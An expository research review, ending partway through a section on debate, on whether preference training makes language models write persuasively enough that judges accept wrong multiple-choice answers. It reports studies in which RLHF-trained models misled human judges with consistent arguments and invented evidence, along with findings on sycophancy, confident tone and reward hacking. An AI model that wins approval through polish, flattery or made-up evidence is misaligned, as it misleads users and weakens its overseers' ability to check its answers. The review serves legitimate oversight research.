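# Persuasive style from post-training and judges' preferences on multiple-choice tasks

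## Judges, answer keys and persuasive style

Language models first learn to write by predicting text. Their developers then train them further, partly on what people or other models prefer to read. One worry is that this teaches models to write in a way that convinces readers whether or not the answer is right. Multiple-choice questions can help test this because each has one correct option. In this field, a *judge* is a person or a language model that grades an answer or picks the better of two. The *answer key* lists the correct options. Experimenters normally hide it from the judge and use it afterwards to check the verdict.

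Take a long story about a surveyor, Ilse, who walks out of a mapping expedition a week before it ends. The question asks why she leaves: (A) she is ill, (B) she has lost faith in the leader, (C) she has promised to attend her sister's trial, (D) she has run out of money. The key gives C. One model answers C, and its *rationale*, the explanation that accompanies the chosen option, is a single line: "She tells the guide the trial date." Another model answers B and writes:

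> The answer is clearly B. Ilse's doubts about the leader build steadily from the opening pages, and her departure is the natural end of that arc. A and D have no support in the text. C mistakes a passing remark for a motive.

A judge will pick C if it finds the promise in the story. If it can't find the promise or doesn't look for it, one answer will seem like careful reading and the other like a guess.

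### Why anyone uses a judge when a key exists

An answer key is enough to mark multiple-choice letters, but it can't be used to assess the quality of a rationale or mark a free-text answer. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) took 8,707 multiple-choice questions that still make sense without their options and gave them to a large set of models, both with and without the options. Model judges used their own knowledge to mark the free-text answers right or wrong. Those marks could then be compared with the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice version, which was scored with the key.

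The other reason for testing judges on questions with answer keys is that developers want to use them on questions without keys, and a judge's error rate can only be measured where the correct answer is known. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, chose tasks with answer keys because dialogue and summarisation have no objective standard for determining whether a judge's preference for an answer reflects bias or real quality.

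*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual formats for model judges. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer alone. The judge may also receive a reference solution, which serves as an answer key. On ten mathematics questions, with the answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials under the default prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference. The sample is tiny and the model is old. GPT-4 could solve one of these problems when asked separately, but still misjudged it when shown the two answers.

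The order of the answers can also decide a pairwise judge's verdict. When Zheng and colleagues (2023) showed judges two similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 23.8%. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found almost no lean towards either position in five newer judges. However, that test used identical answers, which the earlier judges had already called a tie, so it doesn't show whether order affects the newer judges when answers are similar but not identical.

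The standard precaution is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers. Researchers handle inconsistent verdicts differently. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if it holds in both orders, and otherwise record a tie. Chen and colleagues also count a win if one order gives a win and the other a tie. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, discard inconsistent verdicts. Discarding them gives cleaner data, but it probably also removes many of the close calls in which style could have influenced the verdict most.

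The two answers about Ilse form a *discordant pair*, meaning two answers to the same question of which exactly one is correct. Chen and colleagues compute judge accuracy only on such pairs, and Mahbub and Feng also drop all other pairs. When both answers are correct, even a judge that goes by style makes no error, and when both are wrong, no verdict is right.

The restriction reduces the amount of usable data. Two models that are each right 80% of the time, and err independently, produce a discordant pair on 32% of questions (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). At 95% accuracy the share falls to 9.5%. It falls further if the models tend to fail on the same questions, and Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

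### Two sets of questions

The Ilse example is modeled on QuALITY, a dataset that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built from fiction and magazine articles. It has 6,737 questions with four options each, on English passages that average 5,159 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Writers read the whole passage before composing questions. Three or five other annotators then read it without a time limit and answered the questions. The answer key is the majority vote of these annotators and the writer. The dataset excludes questions that had no clear majority or that most annotators found ambiguous.

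A separate group had 45 seconds per question, enough to skim or search for a phrase. Most of the group answered incorrectly on about half of the questions, which form the HARD subset. Fresh annotators with unlimited time agreed with the key on 93.5% of a sample, and on 89.1% of the HARD questions in it. These questions suit research on judges because the answer is in the text but takes work to find, and an experimenter can hide the passage from the judge while the answering model reads all of it.

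MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), tests knowledge with 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Most of the questions come from practice exams and other free material online. Random guessing scores 25% on average. There is no passage to consult, so a judge has to rely on its own knowledge and the information in the answers.

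Answer keys contain mistakes too. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck 5,700 MMLU questions and estimated that 6.49% of the full set is faulty. The faults include wrong keys, unclear questions, and questions with several correct options or none. In virology, 57% of the checked questions were faulty. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for long texts, also had to correct or delete some of the questions it took from QuALITY.

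Errors in the answer key are especially harmful here because a judge that picks the correct answer is recorded as having been persuaded by a wrong one. The problem grows as models improve, because fewer questions yield discordant pairs. If only one question in ten yields such a pair, a few per cent of faulty questions could account for a sizeable share of the pairs.

### What post-training does

*Post-training* covers everything after the initial training on text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic recipe, which produced OpenAI's InstructGPT. First, in supervised fine-tuning, contractors write example answers and the model learns to imitate them. Contractors then rank several outputs for the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning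 adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. Training the reward model on rankings and then using it to adjust the language model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, DPO, which needs neither reinforcement learning nor a separate reward model. For a question *x* with a preferred answer *y*₊ and a rejected answer *y*₋, training minimises

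$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-|x)}\right)$$

Here π is the probability that the model gives to an answer, π_ref is the same quantity for a frozen reference model, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how closely the model stays to the reference. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. It doesn't include the answer key, so if the person who compared the two answers about Ilse had preferred the one for B, this training would push the model towards B and towards the way that answer is written.

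Not all post-training uses preferences. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) also lists reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which bases the reward on a check of the result, as in mathematics or code. This check rewards correct results regardless of writing style. Many recent models have gone through all of these stages, and some developers finish by merging several specialised models into one. A difference between a raw model and its finished version therefore may not come from preference training.

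### Where style ends and content begins

*Persuasive style* means features of wording, such as confident tone, length and structure, that make a judge more likely to accept an answer but don't change the chosen option or the evidence for it. Lambert uses "style" similarly, to mean tone and format. In the answer for B, the word "clearly" and the smooth progression through the options are both style. If the model had invented a line of dialogue in which Ilse denounces the leader, that would be false evidence. A judge who believed the quotation without access to the story would be reasoning sensibly from a false premise. The way to prevent this is to check quotations against the text, since rewriting the answer in a flatter tone would leave the false quotation in place.

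The claim that C "mistakes a passing remark for a motive" falls between the two. It is a weak argument, but it gives the judge a reason that the terse answer lacks.

Some experiments isolate style. Soumik gave judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the notation for headings, bullets and bold type. His score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose, so zero means no preference. Four of his five judges scored between 0.40 and 0.76, and GPT-4o scored 0.10. One independent researcher did this work, on a small set of pairs. None of the pairs had a right and a wrong side, so the results show a preference for markdown but not that formatting leads judges to accept a wrong answer. Mahbub and Feng made an even smaller change, replacing two words of a rationale with synonyms, and human raters found the versions equal in quality.

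Many experiments change style and content at once. A model instructed or trained to be more convincing will alter its tone, but it will also add reasons, pick different details from the passage and perhaps make some up. If judges then err more often, the result shows that persuasion works, but not how much of the effect is due to style.

Style can also indicate whether an answer is correct. If a model writes "clearly" mostly when it is right, a judge that relies on the word will be more accurate. The word becomes misleading once the model uses it just as often when it is wrong.

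### The hypothesis and its rivals

The claim that post-training makes wrong answers more convincing to judges is a chain of three links:

1. Preference training rewards persuasive style.
2. Post-trained models therefore write in that style when they are wrong as well as when they are right.
3. Judges are moved by the style on questions that have a key.

All three links have to hold. Lambert argues for the first when he explains that answers grow longer in training because longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who rate them quickly. He also prints two answers to one question from the same family of models, before and after DPO. They contain similar information, but the later answer is longer and has more structure and formatting. The question has no answer key, so the example can't test the link about wrong answers. Preference training also doesn't have to make models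 less truthful. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as the model it started from.

Even with all three links in place, the harm depends on the format. In a pairwise comparison between two equally polished answers, the polish may largely cancel out. It can lead the judge to pick the wrong answer in a discordant pair only when that answer is the more polished one, as in the Ilse example. In single-answer grading there is no second answer to compare against, so a persuasive style could make the judge more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

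A judge may also pick B for reasons unrelated to style. It may have misread the story the same way the mistaken model did, in which case it would have picked B without seeing a rationale. Goel and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B, as a judge, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's free-text answers correct, against 67% for Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model's accuracy against the answer key was 41% and Llama's was 51%. Across judges, models whose option choices resembled the judge's own got higher marks, even after a correction for accuracy. Models that choose alike may also write alike, so this evidence does not rule out style, but shared error is the simpler explanation.

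The question may also be too hard for the judge. Chen and colleagues compared 11 models as answerers and as judges and found a correlation of 0.71 between the two abilities on MMLU. A judge that cannot answer the question may guess. This explanation is hard to separate from the style hypothesis, because a judge with no other basis for a decision is the most likely to rely on tone and layout.

The last rival explanation is familiarity, meaning that a model judge may favour text that resembles its own output, whatever a human reader would think of it. Judges' preference for their own wrong answers weakened when Mahbub and Feng changed just two words.

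These explanations predict different behavior from the judge that chose B. If it shares the belief, it will choose B when shown only the options. If it is guessing, it should wrongly choose the terse answer about as often as the fluent one. If it chose B because the text is familiar, a judge from an unrelated family should not show the same preference. If the persuasive style swayed it, it should answer correctly or have no firm view before reading the rationale, then move toward B after reading it, and move less when the same points are made in plainer words.

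## What preference training rewards

The first step in the argument is the claim that preference training rewards persuasive style. Even a slight preference for style among raters can change a model a great deal, because training amplifies whatever they favour. Two standard formulas give the size of this amplification.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which turns choices between pairs into scores. Each answer *y* to a question *x* has a reward *r*(*x*, *y*), and the chance that a rater picks the first of two answers depends only on the gap between their rewards:

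$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The logistic function σ turns a gap of 0 into a 50% chance, a gap of 0.5 into 62% and a gap of 2 into 88%. Developers fit the reward model so that these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

If reinforcement learning only maximised this reward, the language model could drift into odd text that happens to score well, so the usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the language model as it stood before this stage:

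$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers that the model now gives. It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. Putting both terms inside one average gives

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

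Dividing the denominator by its sum over all answers, *Z*(*x*), makes it a probability distribution. The objective then equals β log *Z*(*x*) minus β times the divergence between π and that distribution. Training can't change the first term, and the second vanishes only when π matches the distribution exactly. The best possible model is therefore

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

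DPO has the same optimum. Its inventors solved this formula for *r* and put the result into the Bradley-Terry model, where *Z* cancels out.

Now suppose that the reward has two parts, *r* = *a*·correctness + *b*·style, where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and style is 1 for a polished answer and 0 for a plain one. The weight *a* depends on whether raters can check the answers. Say that a rater can do so in a share *q* of comparisons and then always picks the right answer, and otherwise goes by style. Given a right and a wrong answer of equal polish, the rater picks the right one with probability (1 + *q*)/2, so the fitted weight is

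$$a = \log\frac{1+q}{1-q}$$

The weight on correctness is 2.9 when raters can check nine pairs in ten, 1.1 when they can check half and 0.2 when they can check one in ten. The weight on style doesn't shrink this way, because raters can see polish without checking the answers. If they pick the more polished of two wrong answers 60% of the time, *b* is about 0.4 whatever *q* is. With one pair in ten checked, a polished wrong answer therefore gets a higher reward than a plain right one. A rater with 45 seconds for the story about Ilse could easily be limited to checking that few.

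The optimum then magnifies the difference. Suppose the reference model gives two wrong answers equally often, and the more polished one has a reward 0.5 higher, which corresponds to raters picking it only 62% of the time. After training, the odds in favor of the polished answer are e^(0.5/β), or about 148 to 1 with β = 0.1 and 2.7 to 1 with β = 0.5.

The calculation assumes that training reaches its optimum, which real runs may not, and that the reference model produces both answers equally often. The odds depend only on the ratio of the gap to β, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret by itself. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) points out that the scale of a reward model's scores depends on how its developers trained it, so a gap of 0.5 can be large for one reward model and trivial for another. The odds also compare two wrong answers, so they don't measure how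 often the model is wrong. Whenever *a* is above zero, the same training also makes right answers more common.

### Convincing wrong answers against correct ones

The most direct measurement of *a* against *b* compares a persuasive falsehood with the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote open-ended prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Each prompt still has a known right answer. To get a convincing wrong reply, they sampled 4,096 replies from a model told to agree with the user and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

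They then used the reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, to compare this reply with two truthful ones. It scored the convincing falsehood above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions the falsehood still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also chose the correction with an explanation more often than not, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, which is consistent with a shrinking *a*.

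The 95% figure overstates the role of style because the bare correction gives no reasons, while the falsehood comes with an argument and agrees with the user. The 45% figure is more informative because both replies give reasons, though the false one may still contain invented evidence. Selecting replies with the Claude 2 reward model made them only slightly more truthful. When Sharma and colleagues used it to choose the best of 4,096 replies from the model told to agree with the user, about 75% of the chosen replies on the hardest misconceptions still endorsed the error. A selector that always preferred the truth would have reduced this to about 25%.

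Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) separated correctness from style more cleanly in *RM-Bench* by varying both. They had GPT-4o write a right and a wrong answer to each prompt, then produced each answer in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown. Each prompt therefore has nine pairings of a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the richer style in the easy pairings, the styles match in the normal ones, and the wrong answer has the richer style in the hard ones. The prompts include 529 mathematics problems with answer keys and 228 coding problems with automatic tests, along with chat and safety prompts whose answers people checked.

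In one of their examples, a reward model gave a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the false version raised its score to 4.66. With β = 0.1, the optimum would favour the true sentence by a factor of 1.1 and the long false one by a factor of 6.7, both relative to the short false one.

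The table shows average accuracy (%) across all prompt types for four of the nearly 40 reward models that Liu and colleagues tested. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

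The Skywork model had the best overall average. If its accuracies are treated as Bradley-Terry probabilities, correctness adds roughly 1.1 to the reward gap, while richer style adds about 1.0 when the right answer has it and subtracts about 1.2 when the wrong answer does. Style therefore counted for about as much as correctness overall, and for more on the questions with answer keys, where accuracy on hard pairings was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. Liu and colleagues also examined Nemotron, which scores correctness and verbosity separately, and found that the correctness scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily in both subjects. A reward model that doesn't reliably score right solutions above wrong ones has a small *a*, even if the people who supplied its training data could tell them apart.

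SOLAR, a model trained with DPO, tended to favour plain answers over styled ones, since it did better on the hard pairings than on the easy ones. The design also has a flaw, because GPT-4o made the concise versions by summarising the detailed ones, which cut chat answers from more than 350 tokens to 40 and mathematics answers from about 500 to 320. The reward models' preference was probably due partly to extra explanation, which isn't style in the sense used here.

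Liu and colleagues also looked at language models trained with four different reward models. The language models whose reward models did better on hard chat pairings depended less on length and markdown in a separate benchmark. Four cases is a small sample, but the result suggests that a reward model's preferences pass to the model trained with it.

These scores are for reward models from 2024. Researchers still treat the problem as open. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) and *BiasReducer* (2026) both used RM-Bench to test methods for debiasing reward models. *BiasReducer* also used JudgeBiasBench, whose subsets include length, assertiveness and authority.

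### Confidence and hedging

The answer for B in the Ilse example persuades partly by its certainty. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) isolated stated confidence by adding a confidence score from 0 to 10 to the end of an answer. They used pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, which covers open chat, mathematics and code. They first compared two copies of each answer, one with a random score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The two models they examined in detail, a reward model and a DPO model used as one, consistently favoured the high-confidence copy, whether the answer was originally the better or the worse of its pair. When the researchers gave the worse answer high confidence and the better answer low confidence, the models favoured the worse answer much more often than before.

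The same researchers found a matching change when they tested trained models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with an answer key. Two models gave a range of confidence scores before preference training and mostly high ones afterwards. In further tests on six datasets, standard RLHF generally raised accuracy but made the models' stated confidence a worse predictor of it.

Human raters seem to dislike doubt more than they like certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets, mostly open-ended, for expressions of doubt and certainty. Hedges such as "I'm not sure" appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. A reward model trained on these datasets showed the same pattern more strongly. On questions about capital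 cities, it gave plain phrasings an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

This fits the result from Leng and colleagues, who compared high confidence with low confidence, not with answers that stated no confidence. It also means that a model can sound sure just by leaving out hedges, without learning to add words like "clearly". Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of answers to hard questions about capitals. The participants were willing to rely on plain openings about 90% of the time, as often as on emphatic ones.

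Hedges can help readers spot answers that are more likely to be wrong, though. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 to express their certainty on MMLU questions, emphatically worded answers were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32% of the time. Training that penalises every hedge removes this information.

### Length and layout in open chat

Most evidence on length comes from prompts without an answer key. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences: human ratings of long answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions (Stack) and automatically generated dialogue preferences (RLCD). The data mildly favored longer answers, which were preferred in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. Yet among several answers to the same prompt, the reward model's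 score correlated with length at 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

During reinforcement learning, the average WebGPT answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training. Only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Tripling the KL penalty reduced the average WebGPT answer to 120 tokens, as expected from the formula, but hardly changed length on the other two datasets.

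They also replaced the reward model with a formula based only on answer length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat its starting point in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for normal training. On RLCD, it won 64%, against 63%. The judges were language models simulating human annotators, and they may be biased towards long answers. Such a bias can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. Training towards length evidently changed the answers in other ways too.

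These models are small and old by now. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested four later reward models, along with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. They rewrote answers to open-ended queries to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Across all features, the models disagreed with the majority human verdict in 39.4% of cases. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with it more than half the time.

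The preference data again contained only a weaker version of the bias. In a sample of the data behind the four reward models, when only one answer contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with those of a reward model. Reward models seem to rely on features that are easy to detect, even when people are nearly indifferent to them. If so, better raters alone wouldn't fix the bias.

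Two papers add smaller features to the list. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type as possible sources of bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether reward models favour text typical of particular language models. The association accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and for 4–16% with individual models. Familiarity can therefore influence what training rewards as well as what a judge later accepts, though its average effect on this measure is slight.

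### When rewarding style is reasonable

A defender of preference training can reply that style is part of quality, because a clear layout helps people understand an answer. Singhal and colleagues accept that a longer answer may be more informative. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models' strong preference for lists was close to that of their human raters, with a disagreement rate of only about 15%. A positive *b* isn't a fault in itself, and it needn't reduce accuracy on questions that raters can check.

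Agreement with the user can be either a virtue or a fault. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data for 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected the human choice. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors, but truthfulness also helped, and no single feature shifted the chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used a grader that took into account whether the user's claim was valid. In three preference datasets, chosen answers were somewhat more validating on average, but the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate, so some of the apparent preference for flattery is a preference for agreeing with users who are right.

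A rater who can't check an answer may be sensible to go by its tone, since emphatic answers are right more often than hedged ones. But training on those choices can make tone a much weaker clue. Suppose the reference model writes 60% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones in a polished style, so that polish is a useful clue. With *b* = 0.4 and β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of polish by more than 50 in both groups. About 99% of right answers and 96% of wrong ones are then polished, so polish is almost useless for telling them apart.

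### Rewards for checkable answers

The other reply is based on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, then *b* is zero. Two wrong answers get the same reward, so the odds between them stay the same as in the reference model. In the worked case, those odds would be 1 to 1 instead of 148 to 1.

This removes the incentive for style on those tasks, but it doesn't undo what earlier training taught. When the checkable stage comes after preference training, its reference model already writes in a polished style, so by the same formula a polished wrong answer remains more likely than a plain wrong one.

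The closest evidence concerns sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families after each stage of training, using three benchmarks that measured whether a model gives up correct answers when a user objects, echoes users' opinions, and protects users' self-image. Two of the families, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, had a final stage with checkable rewards. After that stage, sycophancy fell by 1.1 percentage points in one of the six comparisons and rose by 0.3 to 11.7 points in the other five. The rewards were for results on other tasks, so they didn't directly discourage sycophancy, and a sycophancy score doesn't measure how convincing a wrong answer is. Still, the results are no evidence that a stage with checkable rewards removes habits acquired earlier.

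Yang and colleagues' main finding is a bigger challenge to the first link. Models were already sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Their sycophancy scores at that point were at least 92% of their scores after the preference stage, which raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. If persuasive style follows the same pattern, the preference stage adds less than the formula suggests it could. But supervised fine-tuning also reflects people's preferences, because someone has to write or select the example answers. If developers choose polished answers, or take them from a model that has already been through preference training, the preference for polish enters one stage earlier.

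## Training and selecting answers to convince a judge

If raters reward polish because they can't check the answer, training a model on their choices should make people accept its wrong answers more often. Researchers can test this by comparing the model before and after training, using judges who don't know which version they are reading and an answer key to check their verdicts. An easier test, which requires no training, is to sample many arguments for an option and keep the one most likely to persuade the judge. Both tests change content along with wording, so they measure overall persuasiveness rather than the effect of style alone.

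### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran the first test with people as judges. They reduced each QuALITY question to two options, the right answer and the most popular wrong one, and the model picked one and argued for it. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to imitate answers and arguments from an earlier study of debates between people, then applied RLHF in two runs with different reward models. The task-specific reward model was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY stories. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users enter their own prompts and pick the better of two models' answers.

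The 35 judges were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They saw the passage, the question, both options and the model's answer, and had three minutes to decide. They stated their confidence in the answer in steps of 25%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions and showed nobody the same question twice.

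RLHF barely changed the model's accuracy, but it changed the judges' verdicts a great deal:

| | Task-specific reward model | General reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the model's answers | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| False-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that judges approved. Wen and colleagues computed it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. They report the rise as "24.1%" in their abstract, but it is 24.1 percentage points, a relative increase of 59%. On APPS, a set of programming problems, the false-positive rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

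These figures also show which answers gained the extra approval. Let *R* be the change in the share of all answers that were right and approved, and *W* the change in the share that were wrong and approved. If accuracy stayed exactly flat, the change in approval is *R* + *W* and the change in wrong verdicts is *W* − *R*. With the task-specific reward model, *W* is about +10.8 points and *R* about −4.8. With the general one, *W* is about +8.4 and *R* about +1.0. Right answers therefore gained little or no approval. If the model had simply become more polished, its right answers should have gained approval too.

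Error rates rose for 71% of judges in the task-specific run and 76% in the general one, so the effect didn't come from a few gullible judges. It didn't come from a lack of effort either, since judges used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. They also endorsed more wrong arguments with 100% confidence after RLHF.

Wen and colleagues read the arguments and the judges' comments to find out why. Before RLHF, arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, and one switched from defending option A to defending option B. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and their logical errors were harder to spot. The model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but judges found the later inventions more convincing. One judge approved a wrong answer because of statistics that, according to the researchers, the model had made up. The experiment can't separate the effect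 of style, such as the smoother progression from point to point, from the effect of false evidence, such as the invented statistics.

The researchers also trained a version directly on correctness, using the answer key. Its accuracy improved, and it misled judges far less often when it was wrong. This suggests the problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

### The missing stories

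Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-ran Wen and colleagues' QuALITY training with the general reward model. As expected, reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But the trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The pre-RLHF checkpoint that Wen and colleagues published already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

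They found a likely cause in the code, which cut the stories off after about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average passage. GPT-4o judged that the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer about 86–88% of the questions. A model that has read only the opening pages of the story about Ilse can't know about the trial, so it can only guess and make the guess sound good.

The reward model had even less information, since it received the question, the two options and the argument, but no part of the story. In the formula for what preference training rewards, this is close to the case where the rater can't check any answers (*q* = 0), in which correctness has zero weight and only persuasiveness is rewarded. Even if the people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model judged well, the model couldn't learn to recognise right answers from inputs that don't distinguish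 them from wrong ones.

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that they had limited the information on purpose because human evaluation is limited in the same way. The first author added that judges in earlier work on debate hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues object that Wen's paper doesn't mention these restrictions, and that the earlier judges had other help. Those judges could see which quotations software had matched to the story, and they either read an opponent's case or questioned the model. The reply is more convincing as a reason to limit what the reward model sees than as a reason to limit what the answering model sees. Raters often work without reading the source, but a developer has little reason to withhold most of a document from a model answering questions about it.

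Chandna and colleagues then corrected the setup and repeated the run with the general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. The training curve in their appendix goes from 36% to 70%. The 36% is below chance for a two-option task, possibly because unfinished responses counted as wrong.

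To find out how much the stories mattered, they kept the new model and the reasoning but went back to the shortened stories and a reward model that saw no story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on access to the text. But accuracy no longer fell while reward rose, which was their criterion for *reward hacking*, the exploitation of flaws in a reward. The original decline must therefore also have depended on the older model or the lack of reasoning. They didn't test those two changes separately because each run took eight high-end GPUs about three days.

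Chandna and colleagues' criterion is narrower than the claim they were testing. If reward rises while accuracy stays near chance, the model may still be learning to convince people. Only human judges could show whether it is, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. They also didn't re-run the training with the task-specific reward model, which produced the 24.1-point increase, though they expect the same faults to affect it. RLHF could also make a model more accurate while making its remaining errors harder to spot. Even their corrected model is wrong 28% of the time, and nobody has measured how convincing those wrong answers are.

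Wen and colleagues' human verdicts are still evidence that training can make a model's wrong answers more likely to win approval from people who have the passage in front of them. But they trained the model in a setting where neither it nor the reward model could usually find the right answer, so we can infer little from the 24-point figure about how large the effect is in ordinary post-training. Chandna and colleagues accept the general point that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

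### One advocate or two

In the earlier work on debate, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) selected arguments for persuasiveness instead of training a model to write them. They also used QuALITY, but only its hard questions about science-fiction stories, with the right answer and the best wrong one as options. The models that argued could read the story, but the judges couldn't.

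In *consultancy*, one model argues for an assigned option, and the judge can ask it questions. The researchers ran each question twice, once with the consultant arguing for the right answer and once for the wrong one. In *debate*, two copies of a model argue for opposing options over three rounds, and each can attack the other's case. Software marked every quotation that matched the story word for word, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. The total length was the same in both set-ups.

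For each turn, the researchers sampled up to 32 arguments, and another model picked the one it rated most likely to persuade the judge. That model had no access to the story or the answer key. This procedure, called best-of-*N* sampling, imitates the effect of training on a judge's approval in a milder form.

The table shows how often judges chose the right answer (%). The strongest arguers were GPT-4-Turbo models with best-of-16 sampling.

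| What the judge had | People | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 60 | 48 |
| Consultancy | 78 | 54 |
| Debate | 88 | 76 |

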